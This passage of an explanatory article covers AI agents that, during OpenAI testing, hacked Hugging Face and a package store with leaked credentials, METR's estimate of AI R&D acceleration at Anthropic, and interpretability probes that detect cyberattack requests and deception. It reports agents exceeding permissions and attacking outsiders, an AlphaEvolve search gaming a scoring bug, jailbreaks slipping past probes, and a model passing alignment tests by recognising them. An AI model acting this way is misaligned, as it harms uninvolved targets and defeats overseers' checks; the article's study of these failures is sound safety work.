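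These attacks on outside companies and people all happened while developers or a government institute were testing models, not while customers were using a finished product. The tests were meant to measure hacking skill, not to tempt agents into attacking outsiders. The targets were real and had not agreed to take part.

### Other episodes that OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's 26 August technical report also described episodes outside the attack. In one, on 26 May, agents in a separate research run found six exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

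A month later, on 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package store and used it until the store crashed on 4 July. Both episodes happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned of them only in August.

On 19 July, the day of the alert that exposed the agents, agents built on a different unreleased model also broke the rules. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI said this model came from the same family as Astra, its next model, but had different later training. This makes it harder to blame the whole incident on one unusually persistent model.

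### How much the incidents prove

According to Kanchwala, Engels said that the individual incidents were not especially dangerous. But IT之家 reports that he was worried by the unreliability they revealed in systems that act more and more independently. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", and Cotra, one of the outside investigators, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that it might be the clearest one "we ever get".

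A common objection is that much of this misbehaviour appears only in contrived tests. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, wrote in its coverage of Engels's departure that models often deceive people or exceed their permissions in extreme situations constructed by researchers. The objection applies to many safety experiments, in which researchers tempt a model to misbehave to see whether it will. It also partly applies to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack, removed safeguards and unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks.

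In an earlier case, on 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online files, but the task was accidentally impossible because the agent had no internet access. It tried to break into OpenAI's package store to reach the files, and failed. Nobody had asked this agent to hack anything, so an instruction to hack can't be the whole explanation for what happened in July.

OpenAI later reran the ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is good news for ordinary users, but less reassuring about Engels's main worry, AI systems that help build their successors. Much of that work would take place inside companies, where OpenAI's safeguards had been weaker than in its public products. Rare failures can also become regular if a company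 runs enough agents.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, objected to how people described the incident. "It's not gone rogue," he told Scientific American, arguing that the agent had done what it was asked by cheating. He is right that the agents showed no sign of malice or rebellion, which counts against reading the incident as a small version of an AI takeover. But an agent that breaks into another company to pass a test is out of its developer's control, whatever its motive.

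The evidence on that question is mixed. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This partly supports the theory that AI systems will seek resources whatever their goal. But the agents' ultimate goal was to pass a test rather than to gain lasting power.

The published cases also do not show how common such behaviour is. Benton, who joined METR with Engels, pointed out that the public heard about the Hugging Face attack because the agents had reached the public internet. Companies may never report similar behaviour that stays inside their own networks. But a growing list of incidents does not necessarily mean that models are behaving worse, since it may partly reflect better monitoring and more openness.

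The danger also depends on how capable models are. OpenAI wrote that, without sufficient safeguards, its models could already find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. It expected many other developers' models to become as capable soon, including models that anyone can download. OpenAI's new monitoring would not restrain other developers' models.

OpenAI wrote that the incident had reinforced the need to keep safeguards ahead of the risks from its own models, and to slow the growth of their capabilities when necessary. It paused some training after the break-in. Chughtai wants companies to slow down earlier, before a new risk has caused extreme harm.

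## Engels's argument about AI that builds its own successors

Engels thought the incidents mattered mainly because AI companies plan to have AI systems build more capable AI systems. According to Kanchwala, Engels's post of 12 September began with the companies' aim of reaching superintelligence through this process, known as recursive self-improvement. Engels accepted that a safe version could bring enormous benefits, but he wrote that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe enough for it, and that it could be catastrophic if the systems were misaligned.

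Engels took the recent cases of collusion, hacking, concealment and manipulation as evidence that current systems are not aligned enough. He concluded that there was a real chance of AI doing enormous damage within five years, high enough to make this the most pressing problem in the world. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) has "immense harm", while Kanchwala has the weaker "serious harm". IT之家's Chinese translation, republished by the news site 凤凰网, is closer to "immense".

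According to the same Chinese article, Engels wanted developers to control the pace of their work so that AI does not become more capable faster than people learn to understand and manage it. Chughtai asked for much the same thing, but Engels tied the danger to AI building its own successors. This makes his argument easier to test, because outsiders can try to measure how much AI already speeds up AI research.

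Benton, who was also joining METR, had made a similar argument the day before. He wrote that if companies build systems that improve themselves, progress may go "from merely fast to uncontrollable", and that AI agents smarter than any living person might exist within a couple of years.

To get from present misbehaviour to disaster within five years, Engels must also assume that companies will hand over much of their research to AI before fixing these faults. Companies have a commercial reason to fix them first. A research agent that fakes its results wastes computing power, so unreliable systems should slow the loop. This incentive is strongest for faults that show up as bad research. It is weaker when a system does excellent research and misbehaves only in rare situations, because the company benefits from its work immediately and has less reason to wait.

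Engels's claim about the world's most pressing problem depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who put the chance at 2% could agree with him if the harm might include the deaths of most people, while someone who put it at 30% could disagree if they expected something more like a very bad cyberattack.

### How the loop works

The idea is much older than today's AI companies. *When AI Builds Itself*, by the blogger engineering87 (2026), recounts how I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that beat people at every intellectual task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

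Good's loop starts with a machine that already surpasses people at everything, but AI companies can start earlier, when AI does only part of the work. Researchers choose a question, and AI agents write the code, run the experiments and report the results. The company then uses the methods that worked to train a successor. If the successor is a better researcher, people can give it longer tasks with less detailed instructions, and it helps produce the next model.

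Anthropic's Claude models already do much of this routine work, writing over 90% of the company's code, according to the technology site The Decoder. Anthropic argued that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work of the kind Claude does well. But the company said it was "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods could produce judgement, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. The loop can speed up without that ability, because each researcher can test many more ideas. But people would still choose the ideas, and their judgement would limit the pace of research.

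engineering87 thinks most commentators worry too much about the speed of the loop and too little about the errors it can carry from one generation to the next. There are several ways this could happen. A model may write or select the text from which its successor learns. It may write the program that scores the successor's answers during training, and if that program has a fault, the training will reward the successor for exploiting it. A model may also write the safety tests. The same misunderstanding could then affect both the successor and the test that was supposed to catch the problem.

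Errors don't have to build up, because developers can correct faults in each generation, and more capable models may be better at finding them. But checking gets harder as AI does more of the work, because the same number of people must review far more code and experiments.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation introduces one serious flaw and reviewers have a 90% chance of catching it. Over ten generations, they have about a 65% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If they become overstretched and catch only 70% of flaws, that chance rises to about 97%. The calculation assumes that each review succeeds or fails independently. If every review has the same blind spot, one kind of flaw could get through every time.

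### A toy model of the speed

Whether such a loop would run away depends on how long each generation takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor. The total time T is:

T = 12 + 12r + 12r² + 12r³ + …

Everything after the first 12 months is the same series multiplied by r, so T = 12 + rT. For r below 1, this gives T = 12/(1 − r).

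With r = 0.5, successive generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, so the total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations there are. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit as generations are added.

| r | Months to finish two generations | Months to finish five | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 23.3 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 21.6 | 40.3 | 60 |
| 1 | 24 | 60 | None |
| 1.2 | 26.4 | 89.3 | None |

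Each generation may need more research than the last, because the easy improvements have already been made, but each new model may also make research faster. If the next generation needs d times as much work and researchers do it s times as fast, then r = d/s. With d = 1.5 and s = 2, r is 0.75 and the total approaches 48 months. With d = 3 and s = 2, r is 1.5, so progress slows even though AI has doubled the speed of research.

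The model also helps explain Engels's call for more time. With r = 0.5, the fifth generation takes about three weeks. A three-month safety evaluation would fit easily into the first generation but could not fit into the fifth. People would have most of their time at the start, when the systems are least dangerous.

The 24-month limit is unrealistic because it requires infinitely many generations, with the later ones taking almost no time. In practice, some part of the work would stop shrinking. Suppose that 4 of the first 12 months go to a training run that AI cannot shorten, and that AI halves the remaining time with each generation. The generations then take 12, 8, 6 and 5 months, and approach 4. Progress speeds up a lot, but levels off at three times its initial rate.

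The most likely such limit is computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this as a question of how far thinking can substitute for computing power in AI research. A shortage of chips need not stop the loop if cleverer researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, but if every good idea needs a large experiment, millions of AI researchers would have to wait for the same machines.

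Whitfill later co-wrote a longer paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement. In a July research note about it (METR, 2026), he and a colleague listed shortages of data, experiments and computing power among the things that could make an acceleration fizzle out. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, represented by s in the toy model.

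The same note describes confusion over the term "recursive self-improvement" that matters for Engels's argument. Some people use it whenever AI helps to improve AI at all. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. In the loosest sense, it can be happening even while progress slows. In the example with r = 1.5, r would have been 3 without AI's help. Companies are already doing it in this loose sense, but the catastrophe Engels fears is much more likely if the feedback is strong.

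### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on the strength of the feedback came from METR, the organisation Engels had joined. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, eight weeks after his post, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

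METR's staff had unusual access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the estimate. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, but did not try out the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

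Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also tried different assumptions about how hard the tests were, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything had changed. METR's overall conclusion also drew on evidence other than the index. Most of the team, but not all, judged that the range should be wider than the interval, and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

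METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, and thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

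### Why the speed-ups people feel are larger

Other figures from Anthropic seem much more dramatic than METR's. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best unreleased model made them work about 12 times as fast, on average. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the earlier level. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

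Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how eight times as much code would affect research. He calculated that AI coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. He also noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had, a small example of the loss of human checking that worries Engels.

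The figures get smaller at each stage from writing code to improving models because each later stage involves work that coding tools do not speed up. An agent may write in an hour what used to take a week, but the researcher still has to wait for the experiment to run, and many experiments lead nowhere. The figures also use different starting dates, so dividing one by another would be misleading. But they help explain how people inside a company can feel that everything has changed while its models improve only about twice as fast.

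### How far the METR report supports Engels

The finding supports Engels's first premise, that AI companies are moving towards systems that help build their successors. METR's connection with him is a reason for some caution, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

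The estimate of two may be too high. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which makes almost any later pace look fast.

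Sceptics can also point out that a new kind of model can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well different curves predicted later results on four measures of AI capability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

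The unreleased models that METR saw make it much less likely that Anthropic made a single jump, with its Mythos model, and then carried on at the old pace. Someone could still argue this from the released models alone. Mowshowitz notes that the unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Even a lasting doubling would not show that the loop is self-reinforcing. If a company doubles its speed once and stays there, its generations take 6 months instead of 12, indefinitely. METR's result is therefore not equivalent to a constant r = 0.5 in the toy model, which would require the speed to double again with every generation. The runaway scenario depends on whether Anthropic keeps getting faster, and METR measured only how much faster it had already become.

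The public can check very little on that point. Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. It also redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative, to remove what it called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

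That is a fair reason for secrecy if one wants AI development to slow down, as Engels does. It also means that the public must trust METR on the point in dispute. Anthropic's public statements had been less informative than they could have been. In August it published a report saying that AI had sped up its research, but less than twofold. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

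AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. News reports left out that METR's conclusion was about well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. Companies can train models on such tasks more easily than on open-ended ones, such as deciding what to research next. If AI progresses more slowly at open-ended work, people will stay involved for longer. Still, staff told METR of early signs that AI was working more independently in some parts of training.

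None of this tests Engels's other premise, that nobody can yet make the loop safe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning threshold is useful only if a company crosses it before the danger arrives. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

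### Forecasts after the report

Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward within two weeks, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines dramatically. Its forecasts focus on two milestones: a "superhuman AI researcher" that can take over AI research, and a later AI that could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He presents this as a disagreement with the project, which suggests that the project thinks it more likely than not.

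Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the most alarming forecast. He said that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. This was a warning about what might happen, not his estimate of the most likely date. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data on how much research its models do. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year.

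Together, these forecasts deserve less weight than their number suggests, because they are largely reactions to the same report about one company. Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their minds a great deal in November should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing the acceleration. He also worries that some are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a substantial possibility. He would not be shocked if there were still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2028.

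Forecasts like these are also very sensitive to small changes in assumptions. In the toy model, raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the limit from five years to ten. No one can measure r nearly that precisely, and METR's own analysis ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. A few new data points can therefore move a forecast by years in either direction.

Engels's five-year period ends in September 2031. If the revised forecasts are even roughly right, AI could take over most AI research well before then, and his timeframe looks less alarmist than it may have when he posted. The five years could still pass without immense harm if companies solve alignment in time or keep close human control of the process by which AI builds its successors. Christiano's pause would go further than the controlled pace Engels asked for, because it would stop the most advanced work until researchers had made progress on safety.

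## Their research on reading what goes on inside a model

Developers can test a system's behaviour to judge whether it is safe enough to help build its successor, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Interpretability, the field in which both Chughtai and Engels worked, offers another kind of evidence by studying a model's internal computations. Their published work is a good guide to how much can be learned this way.

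In 2024 Chughtai co-wrote a test of how much language models know about themselves and their circumstances. That year he and Andy Arditi also found that a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model was mostly shallow. Engels, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed that some concepts a model uses cannot be represented by a single direction inside it. In January 2025, when Chughtai worked at Apollo Research, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the branch of the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network.

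### Activations and linear probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a vector h, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the model represents some property of a text, such as whether it is in French, the activations for French texts may lie in a different region of that space from those for other texts.

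A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a difference. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any total x into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the text has the property.

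In an invented case with only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 1.5. Then w·h = 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, adding b gives 2, and p is about 0.88. This would trigger an alarm if the developer had set the threshold at 0.5, but not at 0.9.

To train a probe, researchers collect texts with and without the property, record the model's activations on them, and adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the rest. The model does not change. Running the probe takes very little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

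The probe's weak point is the labelled texts used to train it. If every deceptive example in the training set is about money, the probe may learn to detect talk of money instead of deception and still score very well on similar examples.

### Probes in Gemini

Google has put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. Chughtai, one of the paper's seven authors, built the first version of the software that automatically searched for ways around the probes, and Engels wrote the first draft of the paper.

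These probes guard against misuse by detecting requests for help with a cyberattack from the activations that a user's prompt produces in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They do not check whether Gemini is deceiving anyone, but a probe for misalignment would face some of the same difficulties because it would also have to detect something rare that closely resembles harmless behaviour.

Harmful and harmless requests are especially hard to tell apart in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask similar questions. One of the harmless examples is a question about how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, while one of the harmful ones is a question about how to carry out an SQL injection, a common attack on databases. A second language model can often distinguish such requests, but having an equally capable model read every prompt could double the cost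 of running the service.

Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough for several software projects. Kramár and his co-authors trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden among large amounts of ordinary code. The linear probe, which was cheap to run, missed about 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

The linear probe can miss a harmful request in a long prompt because it scores each token and judges the whole prompt by the mean. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is +2, and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is about −0.999, and the probe doesn't flag it.

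One remedy is to use the highest score instead of the mean. The researchers' MultiMax design does this with several sets of weights and adds up the results. It detected almost every long attack but also flagged nearly 8% of harmless long prompts, because in a prompt with a million tokens, at least one is more likely to score high by accident. The researchers selected a compromise that takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the effect of a single odd token while still letting a short harmful passage stand out.

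| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe with training on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
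| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe did almost as well when trained only on short prompts.

In Kramár and colleagues' main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had slightly lower overall error than any probe, which does not support the researchers' claim that one of their probes outperformed every language model they tried. The probes did beat the smaller Flash Lite model. Their real advantage is price, because a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model on the same prompts.

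The method that worked best used the probe to classify clear cases and passed only uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. At one setting, this gave a lower error than Flash alone for about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

Determined attackers still evaded detection. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. The researchers acknowledged that their techniques did little against people who adapt their attacks to the defence. The misaligned system that Chughtai worries about would also have a reason to avoid detection.

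Engels also ran experiments in which AI did some of the research. He used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed roughly half the gap between an attention probe and the best performance the researchers thought possible. In a related task, it searched for prompts that would get past a model's safeguards. Some of its early solutions were so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the missing responses as successes. The team corrected the score but found that surprising failures of this kind were common.

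Eight months before he warned about AI that builds its successors, Engels had therefore seen a small part of that process. AI made real progress on a safety problem, but it also exploited a mistake in how people measured success. People caught the mistake because a server crashed, which was easy to notice.

### Why the team gave up on complete explanations

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team originally hoped for more than simple tools such as probes. It wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, much as an engineer might reconstruct the source code of a finished program. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had turned away from that goal. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists Chughtai among that paper's authors as well, and estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time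 researchers work on this more practical kind of interpretability.

The team was disappointed by how little progress it and others had made. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, which makes it hard to isolate any one of them. When researchers switch off one part of a network to learn what it does, other parts may compensate and obscure the result. Most existing methods also worked poorly on large models acting as agents and reasoning at length, the behaviour that now matters most.

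Instead, the team proposed choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest method first. It still counted reverse-engineering as "one bet among several". Neel Nanda, a founding figure of the field, thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him.

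The authors wrote that they were uncertain when AGI would arrive, but thought it likely enough to arrive within two to five years that they especially valued work that would produce results in that time. Engels's five-year warning in September 2026 was consistent with this view, which he and Chughtai had published nine months earlier.

### Engels's test of sparse autoencoders

Much of the disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders, a tool that researchers had hoped would translate activations into concepts people can understand. A single activation vector mixes many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the vector as a sum:

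h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction from a large dictionary, which may have from about 16,000 to a million entries. Each z measures how strongly that direction is present. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping almost all the z values at zero, so only a few entries describe each token. Researchers call these entries latents and hope each one stands for a single concept.

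Many researchers judged autoencoders by how accurately the sum reproduced h. But nobody knows which concepts a model uses, so an accurate sum does not prove that the latents match them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked instead whether autoencoders help with a practical task, training better probes.

They collected 113 tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they trained ordinary probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B model and other probes on the latents that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

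Engels devised the method of comparison, in which an imaginary researcher tries several kinds of probe on practice data for each task, picks the one that does best, and then uses it on new data. Engels and his co-authors compared a researcher who could choose an autoencoder probe with one who could not. This avoids the common mistake of trying many versions of a new method and reporting only the one that happened to win.

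With plenty of good data, the imaginary researcher chose an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance because a probe may look best on the practice data by luck. Autoencoders might still have helped with poor data, since a few meaningful concepts should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. So the team tested them with as few as two training examples, with very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and with wrong labels on up to half the examples. On average, autoencoders did not help in any of these conditions.

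Probes built on latents often did worse than ordinary probes when the new data differed from the training data. One such probe, which detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences, scored a random sentence with the phrase higher than one without it 99% of the time. When the team translated the sentences into French, the figure fell to 64%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The latent was closer to the English words than to the concept of a living room, which it had appeared to represent.

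An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that it had compared them with weak alternatives. When they let autoencoder probes use every token in a text while ordinary probes used only the last one, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they let ordinary probes use every token too, that share fell to 8.7%.

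One autoencoder latent helped the team discover that many labels in a well-known grammar dataset were probably wrong. Another exposed a flaw in a dataset for telling human writing from AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But the team later found that an ordinary probe could lead to both discoveries.

The result is strong evidence against using autoencoders for probes, because the comparison was fair and covered many tasks, but it is weaker evidence against autoencoders in general. The researchers called it a single data point and acknowledged that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not improve probes much.

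Nanda and his co-authors drew a similar distinction when they cut back their own work on autoencoders. They still considered autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but they recommended that researchers who already know what they want to detect build a dataset for that purpose instead.

### What a partial understanding can do

Their best example of the practical approach came from Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

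They had found the direction by comparing the model's activations on just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They also did not understand in detail how the model recognised a test. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the fix was only partial, so 8% may not be the true rate either. But without the fix, Anthropic might have mistaken a model that was good at spotting tests for an aligned one.

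In the discussion below *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected to the change of direction, arguing that great scientific advances usually come from curiosity and that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work around its eventual usefulness. He worried that much of the field was no longer even trying to solve alignment. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could reduce the risk substantially.

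Which of them is right depends largely on how soon AGI arrives. Giving up the search for a deep theory after a few disappointing years looks premature if AGI is decades away. But if it may arrive within five years, a tool that improves next year's safety tests is worth more than a theory that comes too late. The practical approach fits the short timelines its authors took seriously, but it leaves few people working on the deeper understanding that a superintelligence might require.

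### Rare deception and false alarms

Even an excellent probe can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that a probe catches 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million responses, 100 are deceptive and 999,900 are honest. The probe then raises

- 0.99 × 100 = 99 correct alarms, and
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms.

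Only 99 of the detector's 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest responses, but honest responses are so much more common that this 1% far outnumbers all the deceptive ones.

The probe is still useful, because a response it flags is about a hundred times as likely to be deceptive as one picked at random. But someone has to check roughly a hundred flagged responses to find each deceptive one, and people who see that many false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

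If the probe wrongly flagged only 0.01% of honest responses, a much larger share of its alarms, about half, would be correct. Alternatively, a second detector with the same error rates as the original probe could check only the responses that probe flagged, which would leave about 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both get the same kinds of response wrong.

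The Gemini team faced this problem with cyberattacks, which are also very rare among ordinary prompts. It set its alarm thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense when most misses do limited harm, but it would be harder to justify for a system that might be trying to escape its developers' control, because a single miss could be disastrous.

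### Chughtai's work on detecting deception

The calculation relies on measured error rates for the probe. Nobody can yet measure these reliably for deception, and Chughtai helped explain why.

He had earlier worked on such a detector. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), which he wrote with Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, applied probes to detecting a model's own deception. In one test scenario, the model plays a trading program that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie.

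Later that year, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) questioned what tests like this one measure. It focused on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argued that the field lacked them.

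One reason is that learned behaviour can look like deliberate deception. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then run out to play. It may understand that it is fooling its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The same doubt applies to a model that summarised loan applications in an earlier Google DeepMind experiment. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This got past the monitor, but the model might not have intended to fool anyone. To find out, researchers would have to change the model's information about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

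Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one widely used test, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility under the White House and has a reason to hide an incident there from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been playing a character rather than lying, so a detector that did not flag its answer might be right. The insider-trading scenario has the same weakness, so Chughtai's criticism applied to his own earlier work.

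A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and his co-authors told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini was very difficult to talk out of this identity, whereas it readily dropped the characters in tests like the one with the President. If a prompt has convinced Gemini that it is Qwen, its claim to be Qwen is a mistake rather than a lie.

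All three doubts stem from a general difficulty in working out what a language model believes. We usually infer what people or animals believe from what they do and what they want. If a hungry dog ignores a closed cupboard, it probably does not know there is food inside. But when a language model is in conversation, researchers are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and the model's only action is to produce more text.

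### Possible ways around the problem

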